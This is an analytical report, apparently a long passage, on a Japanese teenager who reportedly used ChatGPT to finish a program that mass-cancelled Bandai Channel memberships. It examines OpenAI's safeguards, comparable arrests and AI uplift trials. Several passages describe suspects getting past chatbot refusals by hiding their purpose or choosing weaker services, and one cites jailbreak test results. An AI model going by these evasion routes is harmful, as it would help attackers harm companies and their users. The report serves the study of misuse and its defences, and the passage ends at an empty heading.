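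Comparing the two versions of the program would show how much had changed. A specialist could also measure their speeds under the same conditions, without using the real service, and replace the invented figure of one-tenth with a measured one. Similar versions would suggest that ChatGPT had mainly translated the student's work. If the final version was very different, either ChatGPT or the student had redesigned it, and the conversations would be needed to tell which.

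The reports also don't identify the model. ChatGPT has run on many models, which differ in how well they write code and what they refuse to do. Without knowing the model and the wording of his requests, nobody can repeat the exchange to see what help he was likely to get.

No report from Japan mentions whether ChatGPT refused or warned the 15-year-old. If it refused and he then succeeded on a second attempt, that would suggest he got around a safeguard. If it never refused, it may have failed to detect a harmful request, or nothing in the request may have looked harmful.

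No one has explained why the cancellations ended at 8:46 p.m. If the company blocked the student, the speed of his program largely determined how many members lost their accounts. But he may have run out of accounts he could cancel, in which case a slower program might eventually have reached the same total. The company's server records might show which happened, even if the conversations with ChatGPT no longer exist.

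## OpenAI's rules and safeguards at the time of the attack and since

In November 2025, OpenAI let 14- and 15-year-olds use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, and it banned everyone from using it to attack other people's computer systems. It also trained its models to refuse requests that revealed a criminal purpose. The student's conversation is not public, but if he only asked for help with slow code, as he reportedly told the police, his request may not have revealed such a purpose.

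### The age limit and the ban on cyber abuse

OpenAI's (2024) Terms of Use, which took effect on 11 December 2024, still applied on the day of the attack. Users had to be at least 13, or older if their country required it, and anyone under 18 needed permission from a parent or guardian. The student was therefore allowed to use ChatGPT with that permission. None of the reports mentions whether the student had it, and the terms describe no way of checking.

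The terms also banned any illegal, harmful or abusive use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October, six days before the attack, specifically prohibited breaking into or damaging another person's system, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". If the police account is right, using ChatGPT to finish the program broke this rule. The boy may have asked for help before 29 October, but the general ban on illegal use already applied then.

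If OpenAI noticed that someone had broken these rules, it could suspend or delete their account, and the user could appeal. Whether ChatGPT answers a particular request depends on how OpenAI has trained the model.

### What OpenAI wanted its models to refuse

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI published a new version on 27 October, eight days before the attack. Under the Model Spec, models should refuse to help with illicit behaviour, including by improving a plan the user already has. Once a user reveals an illicit purpose, the model should withhold even information it would otherwise give. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about the user's purpose to decide whether to refuse.

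OpenAI gives the example of a question about the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should do the calculation for someone who just asks, because it is school geometry, but refuse someone who says they are building the bomb. By the same reasoning, it should have refused the student if he said he wanted to cancel strangers' memberships, and helped him if he only asked for faster code.

Under a separate rule, models may translate, summarise or reformat text that users supply, even if they would not be allowed to write it from scratch, because the user already has it and the extra risk is small. They may not correct instructions meant for an illicit purpose or add dangerous details. OpenAI doesn't mention programming languages in its list of permitted tasks. Converting code from one language to another resembles translation, but making it faster improves it, so a model that recognised the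 purpose should probably have refused.

The Model Spec is evidence of what OpenAI intended, but it does not establish what ChatGPT did. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its models do not yet fully follow it.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle unclear requests

OpenAI changed its safety training three months before the attack. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. This worked for openly malicious requests but could fail when the purpose was hidden. It was also poorly suited to cybersecurity, where a general answer can be harmless while a detailed one helps an attacker.

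The newer method, safe-completion, judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During training, each answer to a safety-related request receives a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A general answer with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to offer what help it safely can.

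If a request to speed up code contains no sign of harm, a complete rewritten program would score highly on both measures, so this training does little to make a model withhold it.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised requests from real ChatGPT use. They compared two experimental models that differed only in safety training, and GPT-5 with an older OpenAI model, o3. Models trained with safe-completion gave safer answers to dual-use requests than models trained to refuse, and did about as well on malicious ones. But the researchers had selected requests related to safety, so an ordinary-looking question about slow code would probably not have been among them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5 helps someone whose harmful purpose isn't apparent from the request.

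The same limit applies to the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model on 7 August. In one test, OpenAI took requests about non-violent crime that it already knew the models should refuse, and added known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). GPT-5's fast model avoided an unsafe answer 93.4% of the time, and its slower reasoning model did so 99.5% of the time.

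The student may not have used GPT-5, since he could have asked before August or chosen an older model. Even if he did use it, the exact model would be unclear, because ChatGPT automatically sent each request to a fast or a reasoning model and switched to smaller versions once a user reached a usage limit.

### Why refusing is a poor solution

The request the student described is dual-use, meaning it looks the same whether its purpose is harmless or harmful. Programmers often write a first version in a language they know and switch to a faster one if it proves too slow. Every subscription service also needs code for ending memberships, and an engineer might have to cancel thousands of accounts at once when a service closes.

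If ChatGPT refused to speed up such code, it would turn away all of these people to stop a rare attacker. General advice about speed, without the program itself, might slow down an attacker but would be much less useful to a programmer who needed working code.

The student's code may have contained clues to its purpose. If it did, a careful model could have treated the request differently from an ordinary one.

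### Looking beyond a single request

A model can look for signs of harm in the whole conversation. A question about slow code means something different if the user has described breaking into a service. OpenAI already wanted its models to consider context and, where available, the user's history. But a long ChatGPT conversation can exceed what the model can process, and then the model no longer receives the earliest parts.

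Looking further back across months of conversations would require OpenAI to keep and use more of what people tell ChatGPT. It would also put some harmless users under suspicion. A student who asked about hacking for a school essay in May might get a more cautious answer to an unrelated programming question in June.

OpenAI can also monitor accounts, and did so at the time of the attack. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes monitoring after a model's release as one of several layers of protection. According to OpenAI, automated systems look for possible policy violations, and after human review, the company may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Cancelling anime memberships would probably not meet that threshold. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40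 networks that broke its policies (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025), but one teenager asking about slow code leaves fewer traces than a network.

The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1375* concerns a much graver case, a school shooting in British Columbia, Canada, in February 2026. Automated systems had flagged the suspect's earlier chats about gun violence, and OpenAI had reviewed them and closed the account, but it reportedly did not tell the police. Closing an account prevents further help through that account but doesn't undo help already given, and in the Bandai Channel case a single answer may have been enough to finish the program.

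Monitoring also means software scans private conversations and employees read some of them. Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. OpenAI's *Protecting Teen ChatGPT Users* (2026), a safety blueprint for Japan, puts the number of users at more than 900 million. At a hypothetical error rate of one user in 10,000, a monitor would wrongly flag more than 90,000 people. OpenAI therefore needs human reviewers and an appeals process.

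Another option is to verify users before giving them access to sensitive capabilities. In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a trusted access programme that would reserve some enhanced capabilities for qualifying customers working in cyber defence, SC Media reported. Professionals could then use tools that OpenAI considers too risky to offer to everyone, but they would have to show who they are and what they do. Independent researchers, hobbyists and students could find it hard to qualify, even though many security professionals start as hobbyists.

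Verification would probably not have affected the request the student described, because it controls access to work that is recognisably about security, and speeding up a program is ordinary programming. Extending verification to such requests would mean checking the identity of almost everyone who writes code with ChatGPT.

### Cyber safeguards introduced after the attack

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is capable enough to contribute to severe harm and therefore needs extra safeguards. It calls this level "High". In August 2025, it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, but not in cybersecurity.

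OpenAI's models quickly became better at hacking that autumn. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test, in which participants break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. A few months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised in programming, scored 76%, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. OpenAI said it would plan as if each new model might reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability.

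The first model OpenAI treated that way was GPT-5.3-Codex, also built for programming. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. On 5 March 2026, it extended the safeguards to general-purpose models with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains. This was four months after the attack, so no version of ChatGPT available to the student in November 2025 had them.

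The safeguards OpenAI has added since the attack probably would not have made a difference. OpenAI introduced them because its models were becoming good at attacking computer systems, and no report credits ChatGPT with finding the flaw in Bandai Channel. They would be more relevant if the full conversation showed that the student had asked for help with the attack itself.

### Protections for teenagers since 2025

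OpenAI announced parental controls in early September 2025, days after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. Taipei Times (2025) reported that within a month parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, control how ChatGPT responded to the teenager, and receive an alert if it detected acute distress. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, the controls were available before the attack. They worked only for families that linked their accounts, and there is no public information on whether the 15-year-old's family had done so.

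Age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18, seems to have come later. In the Japan blueprint, published in March 2026, OpenAI dates its explanation of the system to January 2025. This looks like a mistake for January 2026, since the blueprint describes age estimation as new. If so, ChatGPT probably treated the student as an adult in November 2025 unless he had given his age or a parent had linked his account.

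In the blueprint, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult, and that the company will put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom of use. When OpenAI doesn't know a user's age, it will apply the protective settings. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and chat history, and receive alerts about possible self-harm.

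These goals can conflict with detecting misuse. Turning off memory protects a teenager's privacy, but it also removes earlier conversations that might reveal the purpose of a later request.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined many of these measures in a separate version of the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users are moved to it automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The company released it worldwide for free and paid personal accounts, and users placed in it by mistake can leave by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) kept the same minimum age and parental permission requirement.

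### Harm to teenagers and harm by teenagers

Almost all of these protections are for the teenager's own safety. The Japan blueprint covers self-harm, sexual and violent content, drugs, body image and emotional dependence on a chatbot, but doesn't mention hacking or other cyber misuse. News coverage had the same emphasis, as in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026).

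OpenAI probably did not have cyberattacks in mind when it wrote in the blueprint that AI systems should not "instruct, encourage, or support dangerous behavior" by minors. A cyberattack could arguably count as dangerous behavior, but the same sentence goes on to mention dangerous and illegal substances, and the rest of the list is about young people's health and safety.

OpenAI revised its rules again after the arrest. The new *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November and have a reworded section on young people, which bans using the company's tools to endanger anyone under 18. The policies have no special rule for minors who endanger others. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification of protections for children and teens.

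OpenAI's ban on cyber abuse applies to users of any age, as do its monitoring and the instruction for ChatGPT to refuse openly illicit requests. Its published measures for teenagers include no extra safeguard, such as an alert to parents, for cases where a teenager attacks a company.

An alert might help, because a parent can talk to a child long before the police would have any reason to get involved. But OpenAI would still have to recognise the misuse first. False alarms could also get young people into trouble at home for learning to program. Stricter limits on coding help for everyone under 18 would affect far more people, because about 60% of Japanese high school students have used generative AI, according to a survey cited in the blueprint.

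Controls on ChatGPT would also not stop someone from running a program that was already finished. Police say the student sent the false information from his own computer, so a parent blocking ChatGPT for the evening would not have stopped the attack.

### No known response from OpenAI

Searches in English and Japanese found no comment by OpenAI on the Bandai Channel case. Neither NDTV nor The Straits Times quotes the company or mentions asking it for comment.

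OpenAI may have records showing whether its systems flagged the student's account and whether the company took any action. It may have good reasons not to discuss them, since the case involves a minor's private conversations and a police investigation. Its silence is not evidence that a safeguard failed or that ChatGPT behaved as intended.

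## Similar arrests in Japan and police figures on young suspects

Japanese police had linked generative AI to several computer crimes before they arrested the Bandai Channel suspect. In one, an adult with no technical background made ransomware. In two others, police suspect teenagers of attacking a mobile phone carrier and a chain of internet cafes.

### The Kawasaki ransomware case

In May 2024, the MPD arrested an unemployed 25-year-old man from Kawasaki, next to Tokyo. Investigators believed he had used his home computer and smartphone to combine information from several generative AI systems into a computer virus, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). The virus was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands money to unlock them, in this case in cryptocurrency.

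The man had never worked in IT, according to *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro. Prosecutors told the court that he had used an unofficial version of ChatGPT. He reportedly knew that the official services refuse requests for help creating ransomware, so he chose services with weaker protections and didn't mention his final purpose in his questions. Arab News reported that he told police he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI.

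On 25 October 2024, the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years. He was the first person in Japan to be convicted of a crime involving generative AI, according to *Yomiuri* coverage relayed in *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024).

The trial centred on the program because making it was the offence. None of the reports names a victim or mentions a payment. He made the program around 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, using models much weaker than those available in November 2025.

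### Three boys and the Rakuten Mobile lines

In early 2025, the MPD arrested three boys, aged 14, 15 and 16, who allegedly used a program to log in to the carrier Rakuten Mobile's system with other people's IDs and passwords and sign up for new phone lines. The Japan Times reported that the arrests concerned 105 lines obtained between May and August 2024. The police put the total at about 2,500 or more in roughly six months from December 2023, and say the boys sold them for cryptocurrency worth about ¥7.5 million, or around ¥3,000 a line.

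The boys admitted the allegations, according to police sources. They reportedly spent the money at online casinos and on game consoles. One also said he wanted to attract attention on social media by pulling off a sophisticated scheme.

The oldest boy led the work on the program, which The Japan Times says "used ChatGPT". Trend Micro reports that the boys used a chatbot to make the work more efficient and the processing faster. The Bandai Channel suspect reportedly gave a similar reason for asking ChatGPT about his code.

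The attack also depended on a supply of IDs and passwords and on the carrier's weak checks, neither of which had anything to do with AI. The boys allegedly bought the IDs and passwords from someone they met on the messaging app Telegram, and police found about 3.3 billion sets of them on the boys' computers. The National Police Agency (NPA), which oversees Japan's prefectural forces, describes the case without naming the carrier in its annual report on cyber threats, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026). Existing customers could add lines with only an ID and password, and the boys exploited this.

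Police arrested two more 16-year-olds, in March and August 2025, on suspicion of using the same method to obtain lines for resale. The NPA mentions generative AI in connection with the first group but not these two. They may not have needed a chatbot to copy a method that was already known.

### The Kaikatsu Club records

The closest parallel to the Bandai Channel case is the arrest of a 17-year-old high school student on 4 December 2025. The MPD suspects him of attacking the server behind the app of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes, between 18 and 20 January 2025. He allegedly obtained about 7.25 million sets of member information and forced the operator to suspend some of the app's functions, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). The police believed he had an accomplice but had not identified that person, and they had not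 confirmed any misuse of the data.

He had started programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He admitted the allegations and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun. He announced the attack in advance on social media and reported its success live. In November, the police had arrested him on suspicion of buying Pokémon cards with someone else's credit card.

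According to the MPD, he made the program using ChatGPT. The police believe he got the chatbot to help create and modify it by avoiding direct references to cyberattacks. If so, he probably hid his purpose because he expected ChatGPT to refuse otherwise. No report from Japan describes the Bandai Channel suspect hiding his purpose this way.

News of the Kaikatsu Club arrest could not have inspired or deterred the younger boy, because the arrest came exactly a month after the cancellations at Bandai Channel. He could have read about the Rakuten Mobile arrests, which were public by February 2025, but nobody has reported that he did.

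### The four cases compared

The National Police Agency's March 2026 account of the two earlier juvenile cases does not cover what happened after the arrests. Juvenile hearings are closed to the public, so the table gives a verdict only for the adult.

| | Kawasaki | Rakuten Mobile | Kaikatsu Club | Bandai Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrest** | May 2024 | January–February 2025 | December 2025 | June and July 2026 |
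| **Age at arrest** | 25 | 14, 15 and 16 | 17 | 15 |
| **Reported skills** | No IT background | Oldest boy led the programming | Programming since elementary school; competition award | Programming for about five years |
| **Target and damage** | No reported victim | About 2,500 phone lines, sold for about ¥7.5 million | About 7.25 million member records; some app functions suspended | 46,812 accounts cancelled; service closed for six weeks |
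| **Reported use of AI** | Supplied information for the program | Helped with the program and its speed | Helped create and modify the program | Helped finish a program that was slow |
| **Reported motive** | Money | Money and attention | Enjoyment of finding flaws | Opportunity; no grudge |
| **Offence** | Creating a computer virus | Unauthorized access and computer fraud | Unauthorized access and fraudulent obstruction of business | Unauthorized access and fraudulent obstruction of business |
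| **Last reported step** | Three-year sentence, suspended for four years | Arrest | Arrest | Second arrest |

AI came closest to replacing skill in the Kawasaki case. Trend Micro calls the case symbolic because someone without expertise managed to make a malicious program. But it is the only one of the four cases without a reported victim. An extortionist still has to get ransomware onto someone's computer and collect the payment, and nothing in the reports suggests that the man did either.

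In the three cases that caused damage, at least one suspect could apparently program already. AI seems to have added to their abilities, mostly by saving them time. These cases are poor evidence that chatbots turn complete beginners into successful attackers.

The NPA writes that AI is thought to make information usable in cyberattacks easier to obtain for people without specialist knowledge. It then describes two cases. In the first, a 36-year-old man is suspected of using AI to revise fake shopping sites, but the agency does not describe his skills. The second is the Kaikatsu Club case, which is an odd example because the boy involved had won a cybersecurity award.

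Money was the aim in Kawasaki and at least part of the aim in the Rakuten Mobile case. It was also involved in most of the other cases on an NPA list of AI-related unauthorized access in 2025. Five of the six cases on the list have teenage suspects. Two of these are the Rakuten Mobile and Kaikatsu Club cases. In two others, a student is suspected of defrauding an online shop and a teenager is suspected of stealing bank login details through a fake website. In the fifth case, a teenager allegedly tested stolen passwords to find accounts that still worked, and the NPA does not give a motive.

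The Bandai Channel suspect most resembles the older Kaikatsu Club boy, who said he enjoyed finding flaws. But the Kaikatsu Club boy reportedly wanted an audience. There is no report that the Bandai Channel suspect announced his attack or claimed credit for it, though a wish for attention may still have played a part.

The companies' own weaknesses mattered in all three attacks on companies. Rakuten Mobile's check for extra lines relied on passwords that criminals could buy. Kaikatsu Club's server received about 7.24 million false commands, by the NPA's count. Even spread over three full days, that is about 28 a second, roughly eight times the average pace of the cancellations at Bandai Channel. Public reports do not explain why the server kept responding, so it is hard to judge how easily the company could have stopped the attack. Such weaknesses don't excuse an attacker, but they affect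 how much of an attack's success can be attributed to AI, because a faster program only helps if the target computer accepts what it sends.

### How many young people the police catch

Four cases are too few to show whether hacking by young people is becoming more common. The NPA's release on juvenile crime, *令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について* (2026), has figures since 2019 for everyone the police caught for unauthorized access, including suspects they referred to prosecutors without an arrest.

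| Year | Under 20 | 20 and over | Share under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55 | 179 | 23.5% |
| 2020 | 48 | 182 | 20.9% |
| 2021 | 60 | 175 | 25.5% |
| 2022 | 68 | 189 | 26.5% |
| 2023 | 73 | 186 | 28.2% |
| 2024 | 72 | 187 | 27.8% |
| 2025 (provisional) | 81 | 167 | 32.7% |

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the first four years reasonably represent the time before chatbots. The police caught an average of 58 people under 20 a year in that period and 75 a year from 2023 to 2025, an increase of about 30%. The average for adults hardly changed, going from 181 to 180.

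Chatbots did not start the increase in suspects under 20, though they may have helped to keep it going. The number rose by 20 between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any influence, and by only 13 in the three years after that.

The under-20 share jumped in 2025 partly because the police caught 20 fewer adults than in 2024. If the number of adults had stayed the same, the share would have been about 30% instead of 32.7%.

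Chance may also explain some of the increase from 72 to 81, because the numbers are small. The difference is nine people, and a single group like the three Rakuten Mobile boys would account for a third of it. Even if the true rate had stayed at 72 a year, the count would often move by eight or nine through random variation.

Whether unauthorized access by under-20s grew unusually fast depends on which other offences it is compared with. The number of under-20s caught for it rose by 19% between 2022 and 2025, while the number caught for Penal Code offences, such as theft and assault, rose by 64%, from 14,887 to 24,416. Chatbots probably didn't cause that larger increase, because shoplifting and vehicle theft account for much of it. But unauthorized access falls under a separate law, and the number of juveniles caught for offences under such laws barely changed over the same years, from 4,639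 to 4,667. Compared with those offences, unauthorized access did grow unusually fast.

Most of the juveniles caught in 2025 were high school students (52%) or junior high school students (20%), which works out at 42 and 16 people. In 2024, the figures were 39 and 17, according to Nagasaki Prefectural Police's *サイバーセキュリティ通信 第15号* (2025), which reproduces NPA data. People in their twenties were the largest age group that year, making up 105 of the 259 suspects, or 40.5%.

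Many of these cases were much simpler than the attack on Bandai Channel. In 2023, 55% of the cases involving suspects in their teens and twenties exploited carelessly chosen or poorly kept passwords, and more than 60% involved social media accounts, according to Aichi Prefectural Police's *サイバー犯罪対策通信 第R6-3１号* (2024). Guessing a classmate's password to read her messages requires no program, so the totals might not show even a large effect of AI on sophisticated attacks.

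### Why arrests are a poor measure of AI use

Police figures include only the people who are caught, who may differ from those who get away. The Kaikatsu Club suspect advertised his attack, and one of the Rakuten Mobile boys wanted attention. An equally skilled attacker who kept quiet would be harder to find. Teenagers may also be overrepresented among those caught because they make beginners' mistakes.

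One investigation can also lead to another. Jiji Press reported that police became aware of the Kaikatsu Club suspect in February 2025 while investigating a different group of minors. Police who already know one group of young hackers are more likely to find the group's friends and imitators than to find an adult working alone.

The number of arrests also depends on how much the police investigate. The NPA's special cyber investigation unit gained 56 posts in the 2025 financial year, bringing it to 185. Police in Saitama Prefecture, next to Tokyo, caught a record 539 people for cybercrime of all kinds in 2025, 105 more than the year before, according to the force's *令和７年中のサイバー犯罪の検挙と対策* (2026). The increase may come from more crime, more investigators or both.

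AI use is harder still to count. The national statistics on unauthorized access list suspects' age, occupation and method, but not whether they used a chatbot. Investigators learn that only if they find the conversations or the suspect tells them. Almost no such conversations existed before 2023, so AI-related arrests were certain to rise once chatbots became popular, even if chatbots had no effect on crime.

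Ordinary use can create the same impression, since finding a chatbot on a young suspect's computer is no longer surprising. At the 60% rate of generative AI use in the survey OpenAI cited, about 25 of the 42 high school students caught in 2025 would have used it, even if it had never helped any of them break into anything.

Police and reporters also choose whether to mention AI. The NPA described the Kaikatsu Club case twice within about a month. Its February 2026 release on juvenile crime describes the boy as using a program he had made himself and does not mention AI. Its March report on cyber threats includes the same attack in a special feature on AI, as a case of someone using generative AI to make a malicious program. Both descriptions can be true, but they give very different impressions of the case.

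The list of six AI-related cases comes from that special feature and is labelled an extract in its title. It is useful for finding cases, but it doesn't show that teenagers commit five-sixths of AI-assisted attacks, even though they account for five of the six listed.

The police figures also lag behind the technology. The Kawasaki man was arrested about 14 months after he made his program. The arrest came nearly 11 months after the attack in the Kaikatsu Club case and eight months after it in the Bandai Channel case. The 2025 totals therefore partly reflect what people did with the chatbots of 2024, and they do not include the Bandai Channel suspect.

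### Teaching the law and offering lawful outlets

The police response to young offenders includes a good deal of teaching. The NPA plans to cover unauthorized access in crime prevention classes at schools. Nagasaki Prefectural Police tell pupils not to log in with anyone else's ID and password or share their own, even with close friends. Saitama Prefectural Police have written a cybersecurity test, which they use in talks and campaigns to reinforce what pupils learn.

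Lessons like these best suit the common cases. A 14-year-old may not know that opening a friend's account without permission is a crime, since it can feel more like reading a diary than burglary. Ignorance explains the cases in the news less well. A boy who disguises his questions to a chatbot, or changes his IP address about 30 times after the company blocks him, has some idea that what he is doing is forbidden. He may still underestimate how likely the police are to trace him or how much an attack harms its victims. Teaching could address that, although lessons based on solved cases will tend to make getting caught look more certain than it is.

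The other approach is to give young people somewhere legal to use their skills. Some prefectural police forces hold cybersecurity contests for students, both to raise awareness and to widen the pool of future investigators, according to the NPA. Saitama runs hands-on security events for high school students. Japan also has 7,633 cybercrime prevention volunteers, many of them students. Volunteers at the Kanazawa Institute of Technology teach security classes for younger children and have built a website with learning games. Police in Hokkaido and Hiroshima give applicants with enough volunteer experience extra marks in some recruitment exams.

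The argument for contests is that curiosity about flaws is valuable, and that a teenager who has it will look for something to practise on. A contest gives him a system he has permission to attack. It can also introduce him to adults who do the same work for a living, which may matter more than the contest itself to a boy who has learned alone.

The Kaikatsu Club case counts against the view that lawful contests keep young people from committing cybercrime. The suspect had already won an award in such a contest, and the training may have made him better at attacking the company's server. But one case is weak evidence of how contests affect the people who enter them, because contestants who were tempted and stayed within the law never appear in police reports. Contests also offer little to someone like the Rakuten Mobile boys, whose scheme brought in millions of yen.

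It will be hard to tell whether any of these programmes work. Police caught 58 junior high and high school students across Japan for unauthorized access in 2025. A prefecture might have one or two cases in a typical year, so the effect of a class that prevented half of them would not be noticeable in the statistics. Surveys of what pupils know and do online would be more informative than arrests.

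Companies and lawmakers can also reduce the opportunities for these crimes. Japanese law does not require carriers to verify a customer's identity for a data-only SIM, and the NPA has told the communications ministry how criminals exploit this. In April 2025, the government included mandatory checks in its anti-fraud plan, and by March 2026 it was considering amending the law. Stricter checks would make schemes like the Rakuten Mobile one harder for both adults and teenagers, whether or not they use a chatbot.

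## Trials and industry reports on how much AI helps unskilled attackers

Police may learn after an arrest that a suspect used a chatbot, but they can't know what he would have done without one. The Bandai Channel suspect might have found another way to speed up his program, run the slow version for longer or lost interest. Researchers can answer a similar question about groups by giving AI to some people and not to others.

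### What uplift means and how a trial measures it

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with their other resources, such as search engines, manuals or a friend who can program. A chatbot that gives someone an answer they would have found online in two minutes is useful but provides hardly any uplift.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get AI, and everyone attempts the same tasks. This makes the two groups similar on average in skill, patience and everything else that affects the result. If participants could choose, the keenest might all pick AI, and the trial would partly measure their keenness.

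The simplest way to measure how much AI helps is to compare completion rates. If 10% of people finish a task without AI and 28% finish it with AI, the uplift is 18 percentage points. One could also say that AI made people 2.8 times as likely to finish, which sounds more dramatic. Trials can compare accuracy or working time in the same way.

Chance still produces some difference between the groups, so researchers calculate a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. When the range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, meaning that AI may have made no difference but the trial has not shown that it made none.

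### A trial that was under way during the attack

The trial most relevant to this case ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The American research institute RAND ran it for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people of varying skill, half of them using AI, tried to attack practice systems. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both available before November 2025, and others from Anthropic and Google.

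Participants worked through three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack. AI generally made no statistically significant difference to completion rates, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background.

A real 18-point gain would matter a great deal, but the trial is too small to measure it precisely. If, hypothetically, each group had 40 novices and completion rose from 30% to 48%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 3-point loss to a 39-point gain. The result is therefore consistent with AI helping novices a lot or not at all. The results on the harder chains are more informative, because they suggest that the chatbots of 2025 did not bring difficult attacks within most people's reach.

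Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They also compare only the people who finished, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helped weaker participants finish, their slower times would make the speedup look smaller. The figures also measure how quickly people worked, whereas the Bandai Channel suspect reportedly turned to ChatGPT because his program ran slowly.

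AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. The student was well past that stage if, as he reportedly told police, he had written his own code before asking for help.

Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The refusals slowed them down, but the tasks they asked about were recognisably attacks. Someone who asked only for faster code would probably have met fewer refusals.

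Two biology trials used the same method but got different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% for those with ordinary internet access and over 17% for those who also had AI. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory, where AI did not increase the number who completed the main series of tasks. Few people in either group completed it, but those with AI tended to get further.

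Cancelling accounts, like the computer tasks, requires no laboratory work, which a chatbot can't demonstrate. The positive result is therefore somewhat more relevant to this case, but answering biology questions is still very different from attacking a company that is trying to block you.

### Whether beginners gain more than experts

The student had been programming for about five years, so it matters whether AI helps beginners, experts or both. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code). Each participant analysed two practice programs, and the researchers divided each participant's comprehension score by the time taken.

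*Decompiling the Synergy* reports that novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98% with AI, bringing them level with the experts. A summary of Basque's conference talk describes the experts' gain as negligible. The 98% is a rough estimate because there were only 24 people at each level, but the contrast is large.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports a similar result for defenders. Its 58 participants were better at spotting phishing emails and network intrusions when they worked with AI. The improvement was clearest in intrusion detection, where they had less experience with the kind of data involved.

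*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite result from a much larger comparison. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days. The experienced teams gained most from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. The uneven numbers suggest that teams chose whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the result could also be genuine, because an agent carries out many steps by itself and a beginner may not notice when it goes wrong. A beginner who asks a chatbot to explain a piece of code only has to follow the explanation.

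The student seems to fall between the novices and the experts in these studies. If he was close to the experts, the reverse engineering results suggest that AI would have added little to his understanding of the service's system. He may still have been a novice in the programming language he switched to.

### What contests reveal about young people

Trials with novices are rare, and none of these focused on teenagers, probably because a university would hesitate to ask 15-year-olds to practise attacks with a chatbot.

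Student contests offer some evidence. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of results from a contest platform at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Recent newcomers started at a higher level than any earlier group, but students who returned after AI tools became widespread improved at nearly half the rate of those who returned earlier. In 2026, the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was only five minutes.

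Kearns and colleagues conclude that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. The speed of the solutions fits that explanation, but the data can't prove it, because the study had no randomly chosen group without AI and the students may have changed over six years. In another contest study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), all 41 participants had access to an AI assistant, so their results can't show how they would have done without it.

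The contest data are a reason not to judge the student's ability by his finished program. His programming history is better evidence, because he reportedly started about two years before ChatGPT existed.

### Trials of ordinary programming

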